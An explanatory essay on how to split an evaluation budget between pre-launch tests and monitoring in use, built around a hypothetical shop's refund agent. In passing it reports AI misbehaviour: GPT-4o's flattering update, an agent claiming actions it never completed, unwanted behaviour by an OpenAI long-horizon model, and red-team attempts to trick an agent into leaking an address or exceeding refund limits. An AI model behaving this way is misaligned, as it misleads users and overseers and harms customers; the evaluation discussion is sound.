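# Testing AI systems before launch versus testing them in use: how to spend an evaluation budget

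## What can be tested before and after launch

Evaluating an AI system means running it on some input and judging the output. Two features of large language models, the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT, make them harder to test before release than traditional software. People address these systems in ordinary language, so nobody can list the possible inputs in advance. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a test can pass once and fail later. Some teams that build on these models want a broad set of tests in place before any customer uses the system. Others would rather release carefully and study what goes wrong, because they think tests written in advance end up covering many failures that people only imagined.

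An online shop, invented here as an example, has a support agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds in 3,000 conversations a day. An agent here means a language model connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as talk. The shop's agent can look up an order, read the refund policy, confirm who the customer is, send money back up to a set limit, and pass the conversation to a member of staff when it can't resolve a problem. A muddled answer about delivery times can waste a customer's time, and a mistaken refund pays out the shop's money. This design is ordinary. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that the bank Nubank runs for its customers, including one that investigates late card deliveries and can order a replacement card.

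### Tests, traces and judges

An evaluation, usually shortened to "eval", is a repeatable test that checks one aspect of a system's behaviour. One eval for the support agent might simulate a customer asking for a refund two months after the return window closed, and check that the agent issues no refund. Such tests differ from the public benchmarks companies use to compare their models. A high score on graduate-level science questions is little evidence that an agent will cancel the right order, as hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of courses for engineers and product managers, points out.

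Teams judge an agent by its trace, the full record of one session with every message, tool call and result. They need the whole trace because what an agent says can differ from what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says it has made a booking but succeeds only if the reservation is in the database. An agent can also reach the right result and still break policy in its replies, so *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, checks both the final outcome and every decision along the way.

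A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, such as refunding the wrong order, inventing a policy, or refunding the same order twice. A double refund may happen when the model repeats a tool call because the first response was unclear.

Some failures yield to a few lines of code, such as a refund above the limit. A curt tone or a confusing explanation takes judgement. Experts in the domain judge best but slowly, so teams often give the work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Gupta and colleagues list the biases of such judges: they favour longer answers and their own writing, and their scores shift with the order of the answers and the wording of the criteria. A team therefore has to compare the judge with human experts before relying on it. Raw agreement is a poor guide here, because two graders who pass nearly everything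 will agree most of the time by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If judge and expert agree on 90% of traces and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8, roughly the level above which Gupta and colleagues trust the labels. If they would agree on 85% by chance, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.33.

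After a team fixes a failure, it can keep the test that exposed it as a regression test, which shows whether later changes have brought the failure back. Anthropic advises that a suite of regression tests should pass nearly every time, so that any drop in the score is a warning.

### From offline tests to live traffic

The first checks run offline, without real users. A team can repeat them after every change, and no customer is harmed if the agent fails. The simplest offline test asks one question and grades the reply, but a team can also simulate a whole conversation. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) had synthetic customers talk to Nubank's card agent while a mock layer made up the answers to its tool calls, so the agent could work through a long request without touching a real account. They screened candidate models in over 16,000 such conversations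 before any customer used one. This method tests the dialogue but not the bank's actual back-end software.

An offline test covers only the cases someone chose for it. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on a support agent for referral programmes, describes the limits of its own test set. The set contains only requests that an earlier bot had passed to staff, so it does not represent all traffic. It also grades one reply without continuing the conversation, which leaves unknown whether customers got their problems solved. Reusing the set to choose between versions may make the results look too good. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

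The next step is an expert trial, in which people who know the product well use it. They may notice problems that no test was written to catch, but they report impressions, which are easy to overrule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Offline evals had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway, and began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished.

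Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Testers of the support agent would pose as another customer, forge a return receipt, or try to talk the agent past its refund limit. One success proves that the failure is possible, but not how often ordinary customers would encounter it. A run of failed attacks is harder to interpret, because the agent may be robust or the attackers may be unimaginative. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) add in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that companies generally aim red teaming at harms they already anticipate.

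In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of live messages, but customers see only the old version's replies. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists as one benefit that nobody has to invent test data. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the same arrangement for machine-learning models and lets the team log the hidden answers for comparison. The method suits a refund agent less well than a search engine. Customers respond to the old version's messages, so once the two versions diverge, the new one receives responses to messages it didn't write. Its tools are a worse problem, because a shadow agent with working tools would pay refunds a second time. The team has to fake the tool results, which leaves the part of the system that moves money untested. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system might similarly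 charge real credit cards.

A team can also replay old conversations instead of copying live ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a past ChatGPT conversation up to one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. This deployment simulation uses real users' requests and gives the model fewer hints that it is being tested. It covers only one reply at a time, but that may matter less than it seems, since simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The researchers name getting realistic tool results as a central difficulty, and the refund agent has the same problem in shadow running.

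Customers first receive the new version's replies during a staged rollout. The team releases it to a small share of customers and widens the release if no serious fault appears, a practice Google calls canarying. In Google's example, if a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This limits the harm but can also hide the fault, because an overall error rate of 1% may look like ordinary noise, so the team has to measure the two versions separately. A small, short stage will catch crashes and refusals to answer, but it may well end before a rare error, such as a wrong refund, occurs.

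An A/B test splits traffic in the same way, but to learn which version serves customers better. Nubank compares versions on two measures: the self-service rate, which is the share of cases that customers complete without asking for a person, and a satisfaction score, which is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors in a survey after the conversation. These measures can conflict, because an agent that hands every angry customer to staff will score better on satisfaction and worse on self-service. *CARE* uses satisfaction as its main measure and handoffs as a secondary one, because a handoff is sometimes the correct outcome. With either approach, an A/B test shows how versions differ on the chosen measures, but not why. OpenAI's test favoured the flattering model because users liked it.

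Production monitoring measures a system's behaviour in real use after release, and continues for as long as the system runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, divides it into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people experience it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society at large. Monitoring is the most direct way to learn how often a failure happens in real use, but it finds failures only after customers have met them. Live conversations also come without reference answers, so the team must rely on LLM judges, samples that staff read, and complaints. Complaints are few and skew towards severe problems, and a customer who receives a refund in error has little reason to report it.

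### Launch as widening exposure

No single step in this sequence counts as the launch. OpenAI lists small A/B tests, in which some real customers get the new version and most do not, among its checks before deployment. Raman and colleagues class the same practice as an evaluation after deployment, though they treat before and after as a continuum. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation".

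The shop could first try the support agent with staff playing customers, then with a few invited customers who know they are trying something new, then in one conversation in a hundred, and eventually in all 3,000 a day. It could also let the agent answer everyone's questions from the first week but have a person approve each refund, then remove that approval later, starting with small amounts. For any test, it is therefore useful to ask how many people and how much money the system can reach by the time the result comes in.

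### The four costs

An evaluation budget has four parts, and the first is staff hours. The hamel.dev guide reports that its writers spend 60–80% of development time on evaluation and error analysis, which means reading traces and counting what went wrong. They teach the subject for a living, so their share may be higher than most. Expert labels are a separate cost, because a general engineer often can't tell whether a reply applied the refund policy correctly. The guide recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode an LLM judge must detect, whereas a check written in code may need only a few.

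Computing is the third expense. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one run of an airline customer-service benchmark between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and the software around it. One research project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks once, and running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000. But a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. On a related benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times out of eight.

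The fourth item to budget for is delay. An A/B test takes days or weeks to give a clear answer, according to Anthropic, and customers keep the older version in the meantime. Testing can also save time. Alcobaça and colleagues found that adding simulated customers made Nubank's cycle of building, screening and releasing 4.8 times faster. These four items leave out harm to customers, so a plan that relies on live use to find most problems can look better than it is.

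### Imagined failures and observed ones

A hypothetical failure is one that somebody has imagined but nobody has yet seen in this system. An observed failure has appeared in one of the system's traces, which can happen in a test before launch, without a real customer. For example, an employee might play a customer who bought two identical lamps and returned one. If the agent refunds both, the failure has been observed. A forged receipt that fooled another company's agent remains hypothetical for this shop until someone sees it fool this shop's agent.

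Trial runs can therefore turn an imagined error into an observed one with modest effort. The hamel.dev guide recommends triggering an imagined error at least once by red teaming before building a test for it, which also tends to make the test better. For a product with no traffic yet, the guide suggests inventing varied customer requests, running them through the whole system and reading the traces. Invented requests cannot show how often an error would occur in use, however, so the lamp trace shows that the agent can refund twice what it owes, but not whether this would happen daily or once a year.

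Which failures to test for and when to test for them are separate decisions, though arguments about evaluation often confuse them. Before launch, the shop can test for the forged receipt, which it has only imagined, or for the double lamp refund, which it has seen. Testing for observed failures therefore does not have to mean waiting for customers to complain. After launch, the shop can set an alert for a kind of fraud that has never occurred, or count how often a familiar mistake recurs.

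Anthropic and hamel.dev both recommend testing for failures that have already happened. Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes the tests for a feature before building it, but suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. hamel.dev generally advises against eval-driven development, but recommends running tests for past bugs before every deployment. They disagree about whether testing for a failure that hasn't appeared in any trace is worth the staff hours and labels.

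## The case for testing failures found in use

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, tell teams to write evaluators, meaning automated tests, "for errors you discover, not errors you imagine". Husain advises companies on their AI products, and Shankar is a computer scientist who studies how developers test language models. They wrote the hamel.dev guide together. Their argument takes only a few sentences and leaves a step unstated. In its strongest form it runs like this:

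1. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so there is no limit to the ways it can fail.
2. Until a team has read its own system's output, it can't tell which of those failures will occur or which will matter to users.
3. A good evaluator takes staff hours and often expert labels, so a test for a failure that never happens uses up effort that a real failure needed.
4. Reading traces shows which failures do happen, early enough to fix them at a tolerable cost.
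5. Therefore, a team should read traces first and build evaluators for what it finds.

The case depends mostly on the claim that teams can't predict what will go wrong. Husain and Shankar's first reason, that the number of possible failures is unlimited, doesn't establish this. There are also unlimited ways to crash a car, yet driving instructors know which few to warn learners about. If the online shop's staff had listed ten likely failures before launch, and those ten had covered most of what went wrong, writing the tests first would have been sensible. The advice is good only if such lists usually miss most of the failures that occur. Husain and Shankar say from experience that the lists are poor, but they don't report how many imagined failures later appeared.

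This argument tacitly assumes that fixing a failure can wait until somebody reads about it in a trace. That is easy to accept for a confusing reply about delivery times but much harder for severe harms.

One of the consulting sessions behind the advice shows what a poor list looks like. *Evals* (2024), a set of notes on hamel.dev, describes a developer named Ali who was building a text-message assistant for people caring for elderly parents or disabled children. Ali had started on unit tests and on scores for coherence, fluency and relevance, but didn't know which part of the application to evaluate. The adviser suggested a spreadsheet of real conversations instead. In its sample entries, the assistant recommended respite care again a week after discussing it, or overlooked the caregiver's known work schedule. An assistant could make both mistakes in fluent, coherent and relevant prose, so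 Ali's scores might have risen without the caregivers getting better help.

### Error analysis

Reading traces can easily turn into browsing, so *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) sets out a procedure adapted from qualitative research. The team first gathers about 100 varied traces. An AI agent can help by clustering the available traces and picking some from each cluster, so that the pool doesn't consist mostly of questions about delivery times.

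Someone who knows the product and its customers then reads at least 30 of these traces and writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong. They do this without AI help, because AI suggestions would bias them towards the AI's guesses. hamel.dev advises against giving this reader a detailed rubric, because people who work through a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. The reader also records problems that aren't the model's fault, and looks for causes later. For example, if the support agent tells a customer that a parcel has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link, the reader notes the missing link.

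The reader begins by noting only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. An agent that opens the wrong order will then quote the wrong price and offer the wrong refund, and recording all three errors separately would make one fault look like three.

Next, the reader sorts the notes into failure modes and counts each one. A language model can propose the groups, but a person has to check them, because the model might put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under one heading even though they need different repairs. Once the reader has annotated 30 traces, an AI agent can search the rest of the pool for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the descriptions of old ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical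 saturation.

Suppose that the shop reviews 100 traces of its support agent and finds something wrong in 31 of them. These counts are invented, but they show how the method directs effort:

| First failure in the trace | Traces | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an order number that the customer has already given | 12 | Fix the code that passes the number to the model |
| Applies the ordinary return window to sale items | 8 | Add the sale rule to the agent's instructions |
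| Hands the customer to staff without explaining the problem | 6 | Improve the instructions, and build an LLM judge if the failure persists |
| Announces a refund before the payment tool confirms it | 3 | Write a check in code |
| Refunds two identical lamps when the customer returned one | 1 | Write a check in code |
| Replies in the wrong language | 1 | Look for more cases |

The two most common faults account for 20 of the 31 failures, and the team can repair both without building an evaluator. Only the poor handovers might justify an LLM judge, which needs 100 to 200 labelled examples. If the team had imagined eight failures before launch and built a judge for each, it would have needed 800 to 1,600 labelled examples. It might still have had no test for the repeated question about order numbers, which seems too trivial to list.

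But the team picked these traces for variety and then searched for more of what it had already found, so the 12 traces in 100 don't show that 12% of customers have to repeat their order number. Estimating a rate takes a random sample. hamel.dev recommends keeping some random traces in every batch anyway, since they may contain failures that the team's search methods would miss.

A count of failures also doesn't show how much each one costs. One double refund may cost the shop more than a dozen repeated questions. If readers note only the first failure in each conversation, they can miss the expensive one. For example, if the agent asks twice for the order number and later pays the wrong person, the conversation would be recorded as a repeated question. Husain and Shankar allow readers to tag every independent failure where that is feasible, and for an agent that moves money, this seems worth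 the extra time from the start.

Saturation means only that the reader has stopped learning from these traces. A failure that affects one conversation in a thousand will usually not appear in any of the 100.

### Criteria drift

To write tests first, a team needs to know what a good answer looks like. People often work this out only while reading answers, and their standards change as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this change "criteria drift". They built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests grading criteria and drafts several tests for each, while the user marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the drafts that agree best with the user's marks.

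Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers gave them a prompt for picking up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, out of a tweet and describing each in a sentence. The participants were given 100 outputs to look at and had to produce a set of tests.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to grade outputs to find their criteria. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

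Participants could also share a written criterion but mean different things by it. All of them had a rule against entities with hashtags, but if a tweet said "#Nike", one didn't want "Nike" in the answer at all, while another wanted the name without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both people the same test, which searched for the hash character. The test matched the grades of the person who wanted the name, but not the other's. Another participant, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

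This evidence is modest. The researchers recruited nine participants through a Twitter post aimed at people already interested in checking automated graders, and most worked on a task that wasn't their own. The participants had little time to revise their tests and didn't deploy them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting to whatever the model produced, but they didn't run a longer study.

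When the participants moved from "all" to "most", they may have discovered what they really wanted, but they may also have lowered the standard to one that the model could meet. Lowering the standard hardly matters for a list of names in a tweet, but it would matter a good deal if the shop's refund rules drifted towards whatever its agent did. Criteria drift is therefore a better argument against fixing standards of tone or helpfulness in advance than against writing an early test for a refund limit.

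The participants graded outputs that came from a stored set of tweets, without any live users. A team could likewise learn about its own standards before launch by running its system and reading the results. The study supports reading outputs before writing tests, but gives no reason to wait until customers are using the system.

The same paper reports a small comparison of whether more tests catch more failures. The researchers had a model write 100 product descriptions and judged 49 of them bad. An automatic tool called SPADE chose its own criteria and produced nine tests, which caught 49% of the bad descriptions. When the researchers chose the criteria, EvalGen produced four tests that caught 73%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a second task, extracting information from conversations between doctors and patients, EvalGen's three tests did as well as SPADE's five.

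One of SPADE's extra tests searched the descriptions for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", which an angry reviewer might use but a model writing sales copy rarely would. The result fits Husain and Shankar's view that imagined failures make poor tests, but doesn't prove it, because the comparison was between a language model's guesses and the judgement of researchers, two of whom had graded every output. A direct test would compare the failures a team predicted before launch with those its customers later encountered.

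### Known rules and the cost of reading

Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like. Their example is a rule that the system must never mention competitors. The exception covers much of what the shop's agent must do, because the shop itself wrote the rules that a refund must stay under the limit, that the agent must confirm who the customer is before paying, and that each returned item gets one refund. A few lines of code can check most of these rules. The advice to wait for observed errors therefore applies mainly to matters such as tone or the quality of a handover, where tests are expensive and standards are likely to drift.

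For other imagined failures, they ask that red teaming first produce the failure once, as described earlier. If nobody can make it happen, the shop saves the effort of testing for it. That is reasonable when the failure is a curt reply, but it relies on the skill of the people who tried, and the shop might not want to take that risk with a severe harm. The hamel.dev guide allows for such cases. In one of its examples, a legal assistant has passed every test for leaking confidential information, and the guide still recommends running that expensive test before each release.

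Testing failures found in use still takes a lot of time. Husain and Shankar put evaluation at 60–80% of development time, which would be six to eight weeks of a ten-week project, and they expect most of it to go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks. They also say outsourcing the reading is usually a big mistake, because outside annotators don't know the product well and the team loses what it would have learned. The approach moves effort from writing tests to reading traces, and much of that reading falls to the few people who know the customers well. A team that cancels its pre-launch test suite follows the advice fully only if it also gives those people time to read.

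### Products without traces

A new product has no traces to read, so hamel.dev suggests using synthetic queries, the invented customer requests mentioned earlier. Simply asking a language model for test questions tends to produce generic and repetitive ones, so the guide recommends building the queries from dimensions, the ways requests differ.

The shop might choose three dimensions:

- the problem: a late parcel, a damaged item, a wrong item or a change of mind
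- the customer's mood: calm, frustrated or confused
- the history: a first contact or a follow-up

These give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. The team writes about 20 combinations by hand, which forces it to think about who its customers are, and has a language model generate more. The model then turns each combination into a message in a separate step, which makes the wording less repetitive. A damaged item, a frustrated customer and a follow-up might become "I wrote on Monday about the lamp that arrived cracked, and I'm still waiting for an answer." The team reads the resulting traces as it would read real ones, again starting with a pool of about 100.

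With more dimensions, the team can generate every combination and filter out the absurd ones, which keeps unusual cases in the set, or ask the model for plausible combinations directly. Asking the model saves work when most combinations make no sense, but it tends to miss rare situations.

This procedure still requires some anticipation, because teams following the guide start with hypotheses about failures and pick dimensions that target them. But a team commits to much less than it would by writing tests, since it invents only the customer's message and leaves open what counts as a failure. It might write the message about the cracked lamp to find out how the agent handles anger, and learn that the agent can't see Monday's conversation.

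Synthetic queries can't show how often a failure occurs, and they have other limits. Language models often miss the quirks of specialised documents such as medical records and legal filings. They write unrealistic messages in languages for which they had little training data, and they may misrepresent groups of users who rarely appear in that data. According to the guide, synthetic data also often lacks subtlety and edge cases in medicine, law and emergency response. It is therefore weakest in some of the fields where a team most wants to find failures before anyone is exposed to them. An ordinary shop can address these limits by comparing its synthetic queries with real ones as soon as real ones arrive.

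### Resilience and fast repair

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting harms and preventing them, with resilience, which is the ability to cope with harms nobody predicted and learn from them. He generally preferred resilience where dangers are uncertain. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever arrive, and money spent guarding against the wrong ones is not available when an unexpected one appears. A society that allows no trial until someone has proved it safe also loses the chance to learn what is safe from those trials. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it, which resembles Husain and Shankar's exception for known constraints.

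Resilience requires more than monitoring. For the shop, it would include a cap on each refund, a switch that stops all refunds, payment records good enough to trace a mistake, and staff who can take over conversations. A cap limits the loss from a double refund, a forged receipt or a failure nobody has thought of, whereas a test for forged receipts helps only against forged receipts. Even a team that prefers resilience has to set up these protections before launch, and its mistakes have to be small enough to recover from.

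Raindrop, which sells monitoring for AI agents, makes this case in *Thoughts on Evals* and admits that it has an incentive to do so. The post responds to the chief executive of Braintrust, which also has a commercial interest because it sells tools for testing changes before release. Raindrop compares AI products with earlier software. When companies shipped programs on CD-ROMs, a bug could take years to fix, so heavy testing made sense. On the web, a company can fix a bug in minutes, so many teams test the critical parts and monitor the rest. Raindrop recommends using about 100 test cases to catch known problems, then releasing to a small sample of users.

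The comparison works for failures that end when the team fixes the code. A customer who got a muddled answer can ask again tomorrow. Agents that act on the world are closer to the CD-ROM than to the web page, because a fix may not undo what they have already done. If an agent has paid 400 wrong refunds, correcting its prompt can prevent more of them but doesn't recover the money.

Raindrop also points out that a test suite built from past failures covers only problems the team already knows about. It quotes an engineer at Replit, a company that makes a coding agent, who expects any set of test cases to lag behind what users do. This is a fair warning to anyone who follows Husain and Shankar's advice once and then stops reading traces. Raindrop calls its own method essentially the same as error analysis, but its method depends on someone having already described the failure. Customers define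 signals, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and small models search millions of events to find many more cases. Husain and Shankar want a person to read the first traces because nobody has described the failures yet.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI applies a similar preference to entire models. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The policy goes back to GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that those fears turned out to be overblown but that the episode led to the new strategy.

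OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to become transformative in a sudden leap, in which case today's weaker systems would offer little practice for handling transformative ones. OpenAI now expects steady progress, so developers can learn from each system about the next, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks become unacceptable, however, OpenAI says it may test the model in controlled settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself.

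Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to this account. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that the document tilts OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His second point is about the burden of proof, which a company must still assign even if it learns from use. Two companies could both release in stages and study every stage, yet behave very differently if one requires evidence of safety before the next stage and the other requires evidence of danger before stopping.

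OpenAI's wording in July 2026 was more guarded. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company reports that improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, as Husain and Shankar would predict, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

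OpenAI's policy after this experience starts from Husain and Shankar's premise that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But the company still calls testing before deployment essential, and wants to pair it with limited access, close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. Under this policy, testing in use supplements earlier testing, and the company needs a way to stop the system before it starts learning from use.

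Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, moved further towards anticipating failures that November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Experience with one generation of models can help developers design those safeguards, but the safeguards will also have to prevent some failures that nobody has yet seen.

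## The case for broad testing before launch

Teams that want tests before launch usually worry about quality and harm. They don't want to build a system before agreeing on what it should do, or to break something each time they repair it. Some failures would also do too much damage for anyone to learn from them in use. The concern about quality supports early tests more than broad ones, and the concern about harm mostly supports thorough tests of a few failures.

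### Tests as a specification

Suppose the online shop gives customers 30 days to return an item. A parcel takes six days to arrive, and the customer asks for a refund 33 days after the shop sent it. One engineer counts from dispatch and expects the agent to refuse, while another counts from delivery and expects it to pay. Without a test, they may not discover that they disagree until the agent has refused some customers and paid others. If they write a test for late returns before launch, they have to enter an expected result, which means asking whoever runs the returns desk.

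Anthropic recommends writing evals at the start of development, partly because two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about edge cases, which a test suite settles. It also recommends keeping a reference solution for each test, an answer known to pass, to prove that the task is possible. Its standard for a good test is that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. A test for late returns can't meet that standard until the shop has decided when the 30 days begin, so writing the test helps the engineers even before they run it.

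This work gets harder with time, because a team that starts late has to infer its criteria for success from a system that customers already use. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) write that one of the most common mistakes is waiting to test until a system is "ready". They argue that even a small, imperfect set of tests is useful early on, because each change has an effect large enough for a few cases to reveal.

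In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, Eugene Yan defends eval-driven development by comparing it with two older practices. In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code that must pass them. Machine-learning teams have for decades built models against test sets, which are collections of examples with known answers. Yan likewise wants teams that build on language models to define success before they develop a feature, then to score a simple first version as a baseline and to repeat the evals after every change.

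Yan's comparison with test sets is a good reason to choose a measure before making changes, but a weaker reason to invent test cases. A team building a spam filter normally tests it on real emails that people have already sorted, while a shop that writes tests for an agent it hasn't built yet has to guess what customers will ask.

### Repairs that cause new failures

In the hypothetical review of 100 traces, the shop's agent wrongly applied the ordinary return window to sale items. Suppose the team adds the sale rule to the agent's instructions, and the agent then starts refusing refunds for sale lamps that arrive broken, which the shop has always paid. A regression test for the original mistake will pass, so the team will learn of the new mistake from an angry customer. Anthropic describes teams stuck in a loop of waiting for complaints, reproducing the problem by hand, fixing it and hoping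 that nothing else broke.

Anthropic's remedy is to test both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. When its developers added web search to Claude, they wanted the model to look up the weather but to answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. Testing only questions like the first might have produced a model that searched for almost everything. They wrote evals for both kinds, and still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. When the shop's team edits the instructions, the broken sale lamp is an imagined failure, but it is a better guess than most because the team knows which behaviour it has just changed.

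Switching to a new model can change every behaviour at once. According to Anthropic, teams without evals face weeks of testing when a stronger model appears, while teams with evals can upgrade in days. The new model may fail at something the old one always got right, such as reading a date, and tests drawn only from past failures would miss this. The shop therefore also needs tests of ordinary successes, which is the best reason for a broad suite on grounds of quality. It can copy these cases from everyday conversations instead of inventing them.

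Anthropic bases its advice on experience with its own products and customers, and doesn't compare teams that tested early with similar teams that didn't. It also sells the models that those teams would upgrade to. Some of its examples follow the order that Husain and Shankar recommend. Anthropic first improved Claude Code, its coding agent, using feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, starting with narrow areas such as concision and file edits. The team behind Bolt, another coding product, took three months to build its evals, and started after its agent was already widely used. These cases support having evals, but provide little evidence about whether to build them before launch.

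Early tests can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the errors and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. A team that had believed the first result might have spent weeks improving the wrong thing. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

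### Where the two views differ

Both sides want people to read the system's outputs. In Yan's process, the team first labels good and bad outputs, ideally in equal numbers, then forms hypotheses about why the bad ones failed and tests a fix against the baseline. Anthropic recommends drawing the first tests from real failures. El Filali and Bedar write that coverage matters less than signal early on, and they rank error analysis above every other evaluation activity. None of them recommends writing hundreds of tests for imagined failures in an ordinary product.

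Anthropic disagrees with Husain and Shankar mainly about features that don't exist yet. Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. It writes evals that current models mostly fail, then runs them on each new model to see which bets were right. Husain and Shankar would build a rough version of the feature and read its output first. Anthropic's approach suits a company that expects much stronger models soon and can wait for them. If the shop needs its agent to handle exchanges by next month, it will probably learn more from a prototype.

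The amount of work each test takes also matters. Checks in code take so little that the shop can write them before it builds a feature and throw them away later. An LLM judge of empathy takes more, so the shop can leave it until staff have read some traces.

### Failures that should not wait for users

Reading traces works if the team can afford the failures it learns from. There are five conditions under which a team should test for a failure that nobody has seen in its system:

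- The harm would be severe or irreversible.
- The developer can't withdraw the release.
- The failure would be too rare or too well hidden to notice in use.
- Attackers will look for it.
- The team knows the requirement fully in advance.

#### Severe or irreversible harm

A customer of the shop has moved to escape a violent former partner, who contacts the support agent, gives her name and email address, and asks where her parcel is going. If the agent tells him, the shop can't take the address back, so it would be indefensible to wait until this happens in use before writing a test for it. Before launch, testers should pose as a husband, a courier or a customer who has lost her password, and try hundreds of ways to get an address out of the agent. This tests one failure in depth. The shop could also deny the agent access to addresses, which would leave much less to test.

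OpenAI follows a similar pattern for its most capable models. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. That version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A short list allows deep testing, but someone has to keep the list up to date. By August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

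The danger of overlooking a harm is a reason to list many possible harms, but not to test them all. El Filali and Bedar separate risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and their severity, from evaluation, which tests whether a failure occurs and how often. The shop's staff could list 50 possible harms in an afternoon, then spend weeks testing the three that would ruin someone's life.

#### Releases that cannot be withdrawn

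A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall them. People who have downloaded the model can keep using it after the developer finds a fault, and they can train it further to remove its safeguards. The developer usually has no records of this use, so it can't watch for failures or repair every copy.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers imitated someone misusing them by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even then, it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both areas. The researchers put great effort into these two dangers because thousands of ordinary questions, run on the model with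 its safeguards intact, would not have shown what someone could turn it into.

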